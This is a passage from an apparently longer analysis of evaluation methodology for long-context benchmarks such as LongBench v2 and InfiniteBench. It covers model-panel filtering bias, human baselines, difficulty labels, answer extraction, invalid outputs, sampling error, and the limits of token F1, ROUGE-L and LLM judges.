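Like the screening in LongBench Pro, the three-model filter lowers the scores of the models it uses. Suppose three models each answer 40% of the submitted questions correctly, and their successes are independent. All three are right on 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the questions, which the filter removes. Out of every 100 questions, 93.6 remain, and each model is right on 33.6 of them:

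(40 − 6.4) / (100 − 6.4) = 35.9%

A fourth model of the same ability, whose successes are independent of the other three models' successes, still scores 40%, so the filter has created a four-point gap between equally good models.

Real models tend to find the same questions easy, which makes the effect larger. If all three are right on 15% of the questions, each scores (40 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 29.4% on the rest. An outside model that resembles the panel now loses points too. If it could answer 80% of the removed questions, its score falls from 40% to 32.9%. The designers wanted part of this drop, because the remaining questions are harder, but the difference between models on the panel and models outside it is unfair.

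In LongBench v2, annotators rewrote rejected questions instead of discarding them. The effect is about the same as discarding them if the rewritten questions resemble those that passed the first time. It is stronger if annotators tailored their questions to the mistakes of these three models. The quick feedback and the difficulty bonus encouraged such tailoring. However, the rules forbade resubmitting an unchanged question in the hope that one model would get it wrong.

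Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote in such a filter can't raise its score on the remaining questions, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Suppose two of the three models have answered a question correctly. If the third is also right, the filter removes the question and the third model loses a correct answer. If it is wrong, the question stays and counts against it. Otherwise, its vote doesn't affect whether the question stays.

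Li also measured the penalty by simulating filters with stored results from two benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the penalty was 4.07 points with a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. On MMLU, a knowledge test, it was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. These figures don't carry over directly to LongBench v2, because the simulated filters removed a question when about half the panel solved it, while LongBench v2 removed one only when all three models answered correctly.

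The effect can extend to other models in the same family. When four of the eight models on a BigCodeBench panel came from one family, other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than they did with a more mixed panel. The difference is small, but it could change the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

The three filter models for LongBench v2 were GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu. Seven of the 17 models in the first evaluation have a connection to them:

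- GPT-4o-mini itself
- two versions of GPT-4o, from the same family
- o1-mini and o1-preview, also from OpenAI
- GLM-4-9B-Chat and GLM-4-Plus, from the same family as the two Zhipu models

Two of the twelve researchers worked at Zhipu, but the filter is more likely to have hurt the company's models than helped them. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three filter models, scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark. If the three were about equally good and independent, it would have scored roughly 31.5% without the filter, about two points higher. The loss would be larger if the models tended to get the same questions right. Relatives of the filter models, such as GLM-4-Plus, could plausibly have lost a point or so. A gap of that size between GLM-4-Plus and an unrelated model is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

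The filter is also weakest for the longest texts. All three models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer, including all 108 items with more than 128,000 words. If the answer to a simple retrieval question was in the missing part, the models could only guess, and all three would guess correctly once in 64 attempts. The question would almost always pass, and the human reviewer would have to notice that a quick search solves it.

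Questions with wrong answer keys also pass the filter easily, because a model that understands the text will disagree with the key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* looked for annotation errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, since errors concentrate there. The researchers corrected many, but in about 95 other cases a capable system disagreed with the key and they couldn't prove the key wrong. A filter that keeps questions that models fail collects more of these questions, so the human check of the key has to be good.

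Li recommends that benchmark makers publish the panel's members, the exact rule, and each model's result on each question. Bai and colleagues name the models and state the rule, but the fields listed for their public dataset don't include the models' votes, the reviewers' answers and times, or the annotators' evidence. Outsiders therefore can't measure the penalty or recheck the reviews.

### The human baseline of 53.7%

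The reviewers' answers also serve as the human baseline. Of the 503 items, they got 270 right (53.7%) and 192 wrong, and chose "I don't know the answer" for 41 (about 8%). If each "I don't know" counts as a random guess, the baseline rises to 55.7%. The conclusion of the LongBench v2 paper gives human performance as 50.1%, which appears to be a mistake, since 50.1% is GPT-4o's score.

The LongBench v2 human baseline is better documented than most. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Still, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that comparisons between people and AI need human baselines that are transparent and rigorous, and the LongBench v2 baseline is more transparent than rigorous.

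Only one reviewer answered each item. When that reviewer was wrong, the question may have been hard, the time too short, the wording ambiguous or the answer key incorrect, and there is no second reviewer's answer to help determine which. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) had both experts and skilled non-experts answer difficult science questions. The experts scored 65%, and the non-experts scored 34% after more than 30 minutes on average with full web access. The gap shows that people with the right knowledge can answer many questions that others can't. A comparable test for LongBench v2 would add reviewers who had time to read the whole document.

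The median text has 54,000 words and takes over three and a half hours to read at 250 words per minute, so reviewers had to search and skim to answer within the 15-minute limit. Most didn't use the full 15 minutes. They did worst on questions about several academic documents and about several government reports, with 22% correct in both subtasks, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They spent a median of about six minutes on these questions, although the government reports had a median total of 89,000 words. Reviewers received the same fee however long they took, which gave them a reason to move on. However, the researchers made random checks and could withhold all of a reviewer's pay.

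The researchers chose the 24 "expert" reviewers from the 97 annotators by subject and year of study, so most were probably students or recent graduates. A law student, for example, can reasonably judge a question about a contract but doesn't have the experience of a practicing lawyer.

The review rules also lowered the baseline by sending back the questions that people solved fastest. If 15% of submissions failed the human review and the rest became the 503 final items, there were about 590 submissions, and reviewers solved about 41 of them within three minutes. Adding those 41 as correct answers would raise the baseline to about 57%. Models' scores might have risen too, so we can't tell from this how much the comparison would change. But 53.7% is a poor estimate of how well a person can understand a long document, because it comes from hurried reviewers answering questions selected to be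 hard for them.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean

According to Bai and colleagues, LongBench v2 labels an item as hard if at least two of the three filter models got it wrong and the reviewer couldn't solve it within 10 minutes. All other items are labeled easy. This gives 192 easy items and 311 hard ones. Reviewers scored 100% on the easy items and 25.1% on the hard ones, mostly because the labels depend on the reviewers' own results.

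This rule doesn't fully explain the 100%. A question that two models answered correctly should be labeled easy even if the reviewer got it wrong. If we again assume that the filter models were about as good as GPT-4o-mini and that their successes were independent, two of the three would be right on about a fifth of the items, or roughly 100. Reviewers failed to answer 46% of all items correctly, so several dozen easy items should have a wrong human answer, but none do. This could happen if the models and reviewers succeeded on nearly the same questions.

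Bai and colleagues give a different explanation on their project website: the easy set contains only questions that people answered correctly within 10 minutes. This would automatically produce a score of 100%. It also suggests that the published labels depend only on the reviewers and not on the models' results, contrary to the rule in the paper.

Under either rule, the hard items that reviewers got right are those that took them more than 10 minutes. There are 78 of these among the 311 hard items, or 25.1%. This is close to the 25% expected from guessing only by coincidence.

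The labels are still useful for comparing models with each other, but they are misleading for comparing models with people, although the leaderboard shows both side by side. For example, o1-preview scored 52.1% on the hard items, about twice the human score of 25.1%, which is low because the researchers put the questions reviewers failed in that group. A new group of reviewers would almost certainly score below 100% on the easy items and probably above 25.1% on the hard ones.

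Chen and colleagues set difficulty in LongBench Pro using models' results instead of humans'. They took five strong, five medium and five weak models and labeled an item "extreme" if at most one of the strong models got it right. This avoids the problem of hurried reviewers but creates the same circularity for the models, since the five strong ones score badly on the extreme items by definition. The labels will also become outdated as models improve.

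### The audit of 70 items

As a final check, Bai and colleagues verified a sample of 70 items themselves. They counted an answer as wrong if it was ambiguous, controversial or subjective. They found 68 of the 70 completely correct and estimated an error rate of around 3%.

With only 70 items sampled, two errors are compatible with a true error rate of roughly 1% to 10%, or about 5 to 50 flawed items in the whole benchmark. A 3% rate would hardly matter for a model that scores 50%, but a 10% rate would account for a large part of the mistakes of a model that scores 80%, and a model that understood every text perfectly might score only a little over 90%. The LongBench Pro audit was more precise because it covered 300 items.

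The checkers also judged each answer from the evidence the annotator had provided. They could catch a misreading or a second correct option this way, but they were less likely to catch a contradictory passage elsewhere in the document. The true error rate could therefore be higher than the rate measured in the audit, even apart from the uncertainty due to the small sample.

The researchers also searched the web for the answer to each of the 70 questions for up to 15 minutes. They couldn't find answers to 67 of them, which they call "Google-proof", a term from GPQA. Given the three exceptions, the true share of questions whose answers can be found this way could plausibly be about 1% to 12%. So most answers aren't readily available online, but a model may have read the document itself in training and could then work out an answer that no web page states.

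## Scoring multiple-choice answers

Even with a perfect answer key, a multiple-choice score depends on how the tester words the prompt, limits the response length, uses a program to find the answer letter, and handles responses where the program finds none. Any of these can change a score by several points, and in one InfiniteBench task a new prompt changed it by almost 24 points.

### From the prompt to a letter

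Bai and colleagues test models on LongBench v2 in two ways. In the direct setting, the prompt contains the text, the question, four options marked (A) to (D), and an instruction to begin the reply with "The correct answer is". The model can write at most 128 tokens, so it may run out of room before naming an option if it starts with an explanation.

The other setting uses chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its final answer. It takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model gets the long text, the question and the options, and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the second, it gets the question, the options and that reasoning, but not the long text, and has to choose the most likely answer. It can't check the text again, even if its reasoning was cut off at the token limit.

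EvalScope, a program for running many benchmarks, tests models on LongBench v2 with a single call per question. The model reasons step by step with the document still in its context, then gives the letter of its answer on a last line that begins with "ANSWER". EvalScope scores are therefore not strictly comparable with either set of official results.

Next, a program searches the response for the letter. The search can miss answers in an unexpected form if it is too strict, or mistake other text for an answer if it is too loose. The developer who adapted InfiniteBench for Inspect Evals had both problems. On the bug-finding task, models wrote so much extra text that the scores were inaccurate. The developer fixed this by rewording the prompt to get a single letter. On the task with masked names, the program searched for the right name anywhere in the response, and it marked a wrong answer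 correct because the name "ACE" appeared inside the word "replaced".

### Invalid outputs

A response is invalid if the program can't read an option from it. In LongBench v2, this happened when a model refused to answer or used the wrong format. The table shows the first results, from December 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. In the last column, each invalid output counts as a quarter of a point, as if the model had guessed.

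| | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Invalid, direct (%) | Direct, with credit for invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 57.7 | 56.2 | 0.8 | 57.9 |
| Human reviewers | 53.7 | | 8.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 51.2 | 0.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3 | 46.1 | 1.0 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 46.7 | 13.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 40.4 |
| o1-mini | 37.8 | 38.9 | 1.8 | 38.3 |
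| Mistral Large (2411) | 34.4 | 39.6 | 5.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 36.2 | 0.2 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 31.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 31.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2 | 30.8 | 0.8 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 30.4 | 3.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.8 | 36.2 | 4.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 32.4 | 2.0 | 29.8 |
| Command R+ | 27.8 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 29.8 | 7.4 | 28.9 |
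| Mistral Large (2407) | 26.6 | 33.6 | 16.9 | 30.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 206 right answers, 227 wrong ones and 70 invalid outputs. It scores 41.0% if invalid outputs count as wrong, 44.4% if each one earns a quarter of a point, and 47.6% (206 out of 433) if they are left out.

The rule for scoring invalid outputs affects the ranking. Claude is 3.3 points behind GLM-4-Plus if invalid outputs count as wrong, 0.2 points behind if each gets a quarter of a point, and about 3 points ahead if they are left out. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a user who needs an answer in a fixed format. A quarter of a point is too generous for a refusal, but too harsh for a response that names the right option in an unexpected way. Leaving invalid outputs out raises the score of a model that refuses the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

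Invalid outputs can also look like a lack of reasoning ability. The older version of Mistral Large gained 7.0 points with chain of thought, but its share of invalid outputs also fell from 16.9% to 3.6%. With credit for invalid outputs, the gain is 3.6 points.

Bai and colleagues say that invalid outputs are relatively rare and don't affect their conclusions. This is true of the broad conclusions, such as o1-preview coming first and small models staying near 30%, but not of comparisons between models with similar scores.

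### Scores far below guessing

A model that guessed on every question in InfiniteBench's four-option bug-finding task would get about 98 of 394 right (25%), and almost never fewer than 70. Claude 2 got 9 right (2.28%) and YaRN-Mistral got 3 (0.76%).

Such scores probably come from invalid outputs, which Zhang and colleagues scored as zero. Being bad at finding bugs can't explain scores this low, because a model would have to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. If each model was right at least as often as a guesser when it named an option, then Claude 2 named one in at most 9% of its responses, and YaRN-Mistral in at most 3%.

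YaRN-Mistral had contradictory instructions. It was supposed to repeat the code of all four functions before answering, but its prompt ended with "The correct option is:", and the researchers limited its output to five tokens. On the four-option questions about novels, where the limit was 40 tokens, it scored 27.95%, about the same as guessing. Claude 2 scored 62.88% on those questions, so it could pick a letter after reading a long text. On the bug task, Claude 2 may have refused, named functions instead of letters, or written at length without making a final choice.

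These scores show that the models failed to give a usable answer to this prompt, which matters to anyone who wants to use them in an automated system. They don't measure how often the models found the bug, so Claude 2's higher score is not evidence that it understands code better than YaRN-Mistral.

A later test of another model supports this explanation. LOOM-Scope's *InfiniteBench*, a documentation page for an open-source testing program, compares the program's results for ChatGLM3-6B-128K with the published ones. The two scores for retrieving planted numbers hardly differ: 94.05 against 92.21 for five-digit numbers, and 80.68 in both cases for ten-digit ones. But the score on the bug task rises from 7.36 to 28.05, and the score on the four-option novel questions rises from 10.48 to 39.74. The model probably couldn't do the bug task, since its new score there is close to guessing, but its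 new score on the novel questions is well above guessing, so the published figure understated its ability.

GPT-4's score on the bug task also depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 15.74% when Zhang and colleagues told it to think step by step, and 39.59% when they told it to find the four functions, repeat their code and then inspect them. They call this second technique "context recalling" and suggest that a model reasons better after copying the relevant passages into its response.

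That may be right, but the first score is also below 25%, so many of the responses to the first prompt were probably invalid. GPT-4 could have raised its score considerably just by guessing whenever it would otherwise have given no valid answer. To separate the two effects, a tester would need the share of invalid outputs under each prompt. The main results give 39.59%, and a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that a different instruction had produced a score less than half as high.

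### Guessing and the answer key

Since guessing earns 25% on average, 50% on a four-option test is less impressive than 50% on a test with written answers. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales the score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1:

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4o's score from 50.1% to 33.5%, the human reviewers' from 53.7% to 38.3%, and o1-preview's from 57.7% to 43.6%. The order stays the same. The differences between scores grow by a third, but so does the margin of error, so the correction doesn't make a small lead any more convincing.

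The corrected figure estimates the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, assuming it picks at random among all four options on the rest. If the model can rule out two options and guesses between the others, it will be right half the time, and the estimate will be too high because it includes some of those correct guesses.

The formula also assumes that the model's guesses are right 25% of the time. That isn't quite true of LongBench v2, where the correct answer is A for 19% of questions, B for 25%, C for 30% and D for 26%. Random shuffling of the options would produce an imbalance this large only about once in a hundred times. In the direct setting, nine of the 16 models in the table scored within four points of the score from always answering C.

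The imbalance matters for better models too. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40% of the questions, spread evenly over the four letters. One answers C whenever it is unsure and the other answers A:

- always C when unsure: 40 + 60 × 0.30 = 58%
- always A when unsure: 40 + 60 × 0.19 = 51.4%

The two models are equally capable, but their scores differ by 6.6 points. Real models rarely prefer one letter so strongly, so the effect would usually be smaller. Benchmark makers can avoid it by making each letter the right answer equally often.

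### Sampling error and the four-point lead

The 503 questions are a small sample of all the questions that people could ask about long documents. With a different 503 of the same kind, each model's score would be somewhat different. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For o1-preview, p is 0.577 and n is 503, so the margin is about 4.3 points either way. On the 108 longest texts, the margin for a score near 50% is about 9.4 points. GPT-4o scored 40.2% on those texts and Qwen2.5-72B scored 41.7%. This difference of one or two questions is too small to show which model handles very long texts better.

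Bai and colleagues report that o1-preview beat the human reviewers by 4 points, or about 20 questions. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6.1 points, so the true difference could plausibly range from 2 points in favor of the reviewers to 10 points in favor of o1-preview.

But o1-preview and the reviewers answered the same questions, so they can be compared using only the questions that exactly one of them got right. This paired comparison is more sensitive because it removes the variation from questions that are easy or hard for everyone. For example, suppose one model beats another by 25 questions, or 5 points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the gap is too small to rule out chance. But if only one model was right on 101 of the questions, and the better model got 63 of those and the other 38, chance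 would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 80 times.

A proper paired test needs the result on every question, which isn't public for the reviewers, but the published totals are enough to calculate the best case for o1-preview. The reviewers got all 192 easy questions right, while o1-preview missed about 64 of them. Of the 311 hard questions, o1-preview got about 162 right and the reviewers got 78. If o1-preview's correct answers included all 78 of those, it alone was right on about 84. That leaves at least about 148 questions on which only one side was right, and at that minimum the split was 84 to 64 in o1-preview's favor. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. With more such questions, the evidence of a difference would be weaker.

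The 4-point lead isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whichever test is used. Its size also depends on the scoring rules. Reviewers were told not to guess when they were stuck, whereas the models' prompts didn't offer an "I don't know" option. If each invalid output or "I don't know" earns a quarter of a point, the lead shrinks to 2.2 points. With the chain-of-thought prompt and no such credit, it is 2.5 points.

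On the 180 shortest texts, o1-preview outscored the reviewers by 15.4 points, a gap that chance can't easily explain. But the reviewers scored only 47.2% on these texts, lower than on longer ones. They did poorly on academic questions, which mostly come with fairly short texts, so the types of question in this group may matter more than the length of the texts.

### The order and labels of the options

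Moving the right answer from B to D can change a model's response to an otherwise identical question. Earlier studies found that language models are biased toward certain answer positions. One remedy is circular evaluation, in which the tester repeats each question with the options rotated through the positions.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found that answer format can change scores even when option order is controlled for. They tested seven models on five sets of questions about images, using circular evaluation to control for order. They varied only the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separator between options, which gave 48 formats with the same meaning. In the worst case, a change of format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first place, with a difference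 of nearly 50 points. Newer models were steadier, but GPT-5.2-mini still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on one dataset.

Part of the cause is how models split text into tokens. Some models combine an opening bracket and a letter into one token, "(A", so the letter the model must produce never appears on its own in the prompt. These models often lost accuracy in the affected formats. The official LongBench v2 prompt uses "(A)", EvalScope's version uses "A)" and InfiniteBench uses "A.", so the same model could score slightly better with one format than another for reasons unrelated to how well it reads.

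The effect on rankings can be much smaller for text questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared the rankings of 31 models on ARC, a set of school science questions, before and after such changes. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.96 after shuffling the options, 0.98 after replacing the option letters with numbers and 0.93 after rewording the instructions. When models differ widely in ability, the correlation can be high even if models with similar scores swap places.

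Neither study used long documents, so we can't infer from them how large these effects are in LongBench v2. EvalScope's documentation says that LongBench v2's answer options don't need shuffling. Rotating the options through all four positions would test this, but the model would have to process each long text four times unless the software could reuse the processing from the first run.

### Penalties and credit for abstaining

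Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model scores at least as well by guessing as by leaving a question blank. Schools have long used other rules, and *Check The Scoreboard* applies six of them to language models. The researchers took 1,000 short questions from each of three benchmarks, ranging from school science to graduate-level subjects. They changed the prompt to explain how the model should respond and the scoring to match. The last column below gives the rank correlation with plain accuracy on ARC.

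| Scheme | What the model does | Points with four options | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence marking | Picks an option and states low, medium or high confidence | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | Picks an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Probabilities | Gives each option a probability | More for a higher probability on the right option | 0.86 |
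| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the attempt | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/3 for each wrong option listed, but 0 in total if it lists the right one | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalty | The same | 1/3 for each wrong option listed, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |

Under negative marking, a blind guess scores zero on average, because it has a one-in-four chance of gaining a point and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point. Under confidence marking, high confidence improves the expected score only if the model has more than an 80% chance of being right.

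These two schemes changed the ranking no more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. The other four changed it more, and the researchers conclude that they test different abilities, such as ruling out wrong options or correcting a mistake. The detailed scores suggest that formatting also played a part. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right under the ordinary rule but scored exactly 0 when it had to give probabilities, most likely because the program couldn't read its responses. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.3% under the ordinary rule and 94.0% under negative marking. Penalties can only lower a score, so it must have given more right answers with the negative-marking prompt.

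The schemes do show behavior that accuracy doesn't. Command R+ abstained more often than any other model on all three benchmarks, while GPT models rarely abstained. Scores from answering until correct agreed best with the preferences of users on LLM Arena, a website where people vote on models' responses. But the repeated attempts raised the median input on the hardest benchmark from about 1,600 tokens to 45,700. With long documents, each new attempt would include the whole text again.

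Negative marking takes much less work, and it can be applied to the old LongBench v2 results if invalid outputs count as abstentions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets one point for each of its 206 right answers and loses a third of a point for each of its 227 wrong ones, which comes to 25.9% of the 503 possible points. Giving a quarter of a point for each invalid output and then correcting for chance produces the same figure. However, a model told about the penalty might have abstained more often, so rescoring the old results doesn't replace a new test.

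*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) is a long-context benchmark designed with penalties for wrong answers. A program generates criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and models answer questions about how the evidence fits together. Every prompt gives the model the option to abstain. A wrong answer to a single-choice question loses 0.2 points, while ordering tasks and questions with several right options allow partial credit. On a four-option question, this penalty would be too small to discourage guessing, because a blind guess would still score 0.1 points on average.

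The results on 1,414 questions show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Average points | Fully correct (%) | No answer (%) | Fully correct among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.287 | 20.3 | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.265 | 22.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 |

GPT-5.1 has the higher average score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gives more fully correct answers and is right much more often when it answers. Partial credit probably helped GPT-5.1, which attempted more questions, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.1's extra attempts may be useful to someone who checks every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is safer for someone who acts on the answers without checking them, though almost two in three of its answers are still not fully correct.

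## Scoring written answers

Written answers are hard to grade because the grader must decide whether, for example, "yellow", "a yellow one" and "She wore the yellow silk dress" all deserve full credit.

### The metrics in InfiniteBench

In most of InfiniteBench's written tasks, the answer is a single number, string or name.

| Written task | Metric |
|---|---|
| Pass key, ten-digit number, key-value lookup | Accuracy: the number or string must be right |
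| Function chains, finding a number | Accuracy: the number must be right |
| Masked names | Accuracy: the response must contain the right name |
| Long sums | Number of correct running totals before the first mistake |
| Written questions on English and Chinese novels | Token F1 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE-L |

The InfiniteBench project page lists the metric for the novel questions as "ROUGE F1", but the released scoring code computes token F1 instead. LOOM-Scope's version of the benchmark also lists the metric as F1.

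### Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L

Scoring programs usually tidy up both texts before comparing them. An exact-match program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, puts them in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. "The yellow dress." and "Yellow dress" then count as identical. The score is

exact match = 1 if the two tidied texts are the same, otherwise 0

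Token F1 gives partial credit. "Token" here means a word, not the unit a language model reads. The program counts the words that the answer and the reference have in common, in any order:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several accepted references, the program normally keeps the best score.

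ROUGE-L uses the same formula but replaces the shared words with the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If that sequence has L words, the summary has n and the reference has m, then

precision = L / n, recall = L / m, ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

ROUGE-L-Sum splits the reference and the summary at line breaks and compares each line of the reference with all the lines of the summary. A summary's line breaks can therefore change its score slightly.

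### When token F1 prefers the wrong answer

Take InfiniteBench's question about the color of A's dress, and suppose the reference is "yellow silk dress". The scores, after removing articles, are:

| Answer | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| she wore a yellow dress | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| blue silk dress | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
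| she wore a yellow silk dress | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The only wrong answer scores higher than two of the three right ones because the formula gives "silk" as much weight as the color. Exact match would give all four answers zero. The reference is partly to blame because it contains more than the question asks for. If it were just "yellow", the blue dress answer would score 0 and the one-word answer 1, but "she wore a yellow dress" would score only 0.40.

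InfiniteBench's code can also give partial credit to wrong Chinese answers, because it compares them character by character. The usual words for yellow and blue each have two characters and share the second, which means "color". A model that answers "blue" instead of "yellow" therefore gets a token F1 score of 0.50. Another scoring program on Hugging Face splits Chinese text into words before computing ROUGE-L. Doing the same before computing token F1 would reduce the score for "blue" to zero.

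Token F1 also penalizes long answers. A model that gives the correct three-word answer within a 40-word paragraph scores about 0.14. This is why Zhang and colleagues end their prompt for the English questions with "Be very concise."

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a long-context benchmark that reuses some of InfiniteBench's tasks, shows how much the form of an answer can affect its score. Models were run on InfiniteBench's English novel questions with and without two sample questions and answers in the prompt. With the samples, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 29.8 to 48.6 and GPT-4o-mini from 28.8 to 47.1. The samples probably helped by showing the models how short the answers should be. They didn't include the novels they were about, so they couldn't have made the models better at reading novels. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose only from 46.4 to 47.2, so adding the samples moved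 it from well ahead of GPT-4o to slightly behind.

An average F1 is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 22.22 on the English questions, which could mean that it answered 22% of them perfectly and the rest with no overlap, or that nearly every answer shared a word or two with the reference answer.

### What a summary score of 9 to 18 can tell apart

Suppose a reference summary contains the sentence "Anna leaves her husband and moves to Paris". One model writes "Anna ends the marriage and starts again in France", a fair paraphrase. It shares only two words in order with the reference, "Anna" and "and", so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 2 / (9 + 8) = 0.24. Another model writes "Her husband leaves Anna and moves to Paris", which reverses who leaves whom. It shares six words in order with the reference and scores 0.75. Its token F1 would be 1, because it has exactly the same words as the reference.

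In the first InfiniteBench results, Kimi-Chat scored 17.93 on summaries, GPT-4 14.73, Claude 2 14.45 and YaRN-Mistral 9.09. Length alone could explain a gap like the one between Kimi-Chat and GPT-4. The prompt only tells the model to summarize the book, and the references average 1,100 tokens, or about 825 words. Suppose one model writes 250 words, of which 80 match the reference in order, and another writes 400 words, of which 110 match:

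- shorter summary: 2 × 80 / (250 + 825) = 14.9%
- longer summary: 2 × 110 / (400 + 825) = 18.0%

The longer summary scores higher even though a smaller share of its words match.

Yen and colleagues scored summaries of the same novels with both ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, which compared the content of each summary with the reference. The models could read up to 128,000 tokens of each book.

| | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
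|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores almost as high as GPT-4o on ROUGE-L and higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ROUGE-L scores also change little when a model is given more of the book. GPT-4o's score rose from 15.9 with about the first 8,000 tokens to 17.0 with 128,000, while the judge's score rose from 13.6 to 32.9.

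One of the Mistral model's summaries repeated a single sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times. The judge gave it a zero, but its ROUGE-L score was 12.3. That is higher than YaRN-Mistral's average in InfiniteBench and about two points below Claude 2's, although the versions of ROUGE-L differ slightly.

A score near 9 can therefore indicate faulty output, such as repetition or extreme brevity. Differences between 14 and 18 are not evidence that one model understood the novels better than another. Higher scores can also mislead. When Yen and colleagues ran InfiniteBench's original code, Llama 3.1 70B scored 31.3 on summaries and GPT-4o scored 21.5, the opposite of the judge's ranking.

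ROUGE-L remains in use because it is free and gives the same result every time. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score summaries of United Nations reports in six languages. For a task in which the model writes a missing paragraph, *MGAL* uses ROUGE-L alongside an LLM judge and human raters.

### How an LLM judge grades an answer

The judge in HELMET is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Yen and colleagues use it for summaries and for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts that often have long answers. The procedure for NarrativeQA is:

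1. The judge receives the question, one or more correct answers, and the model's answer. It doesn't receive the book.
2. It rates fluency as 1 if the answer is coherent and complete, or 0 if it is repetitive, unfinished or gibberish.
3. It rates correctness from 0 to 3. An answer gets 0 if it disagrees with the references, 1 if it partly agrees, 2 if it is correct but adds irrelevant information, and 3 if it is correct and relevant.
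4. A program multiplies the two ratings and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100.

Under these rules, "She wore a yellow dress" should get a 3 and "Blue silk dress" should get a 0. The correctness scale puts the two answers in the right order, but a judge might still give "Blue silk dress" an undeserved 1 for the right fabric, which would be worth 33 points.

F1 gave a misleading result on NarrativeQA, where Claude scored below Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, because it added conversational text to its answers. The judge ranked Claude higher. Yen and colleagues kept a word-overlap score for the InfiniteBench questions, where most answers are names.

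For summaries, GPT-4o breaks the reference into key points, which the researchers save and reuse. It then checks what share of the key points the model's summary supports (recall) and what share of the summary's sentences the reference supports (precision). Suppose a summary covers 8 of 20 key points, and the reference supports 12 of its 15 sentences. Recall is 40%, precision is 80%, and their F1 is 53.3%. The program multiplies the F1 by the fluency rating, so an incoherent or endlessly repetitive summary gets zero.

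Judges seldom get the full text, because providing it would be expensive and a judge that reads long texts badly would make the same kinds of mistakes the benchmark is meant to measure. Without the text, the judge depends entirely on the reference answer. If a model mentions a minor character whom the reference leaves out, that sentence lowers precision even if it is true. The judge will also mark a correct answer as wrong if the reference is wrong.

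### Checking the judge against people

To check a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and measure the agreement, often with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each accept half of the answers, they will agree on 50% of them by chance. A κ of 0.76 then means they agreed on 88% of the answers.

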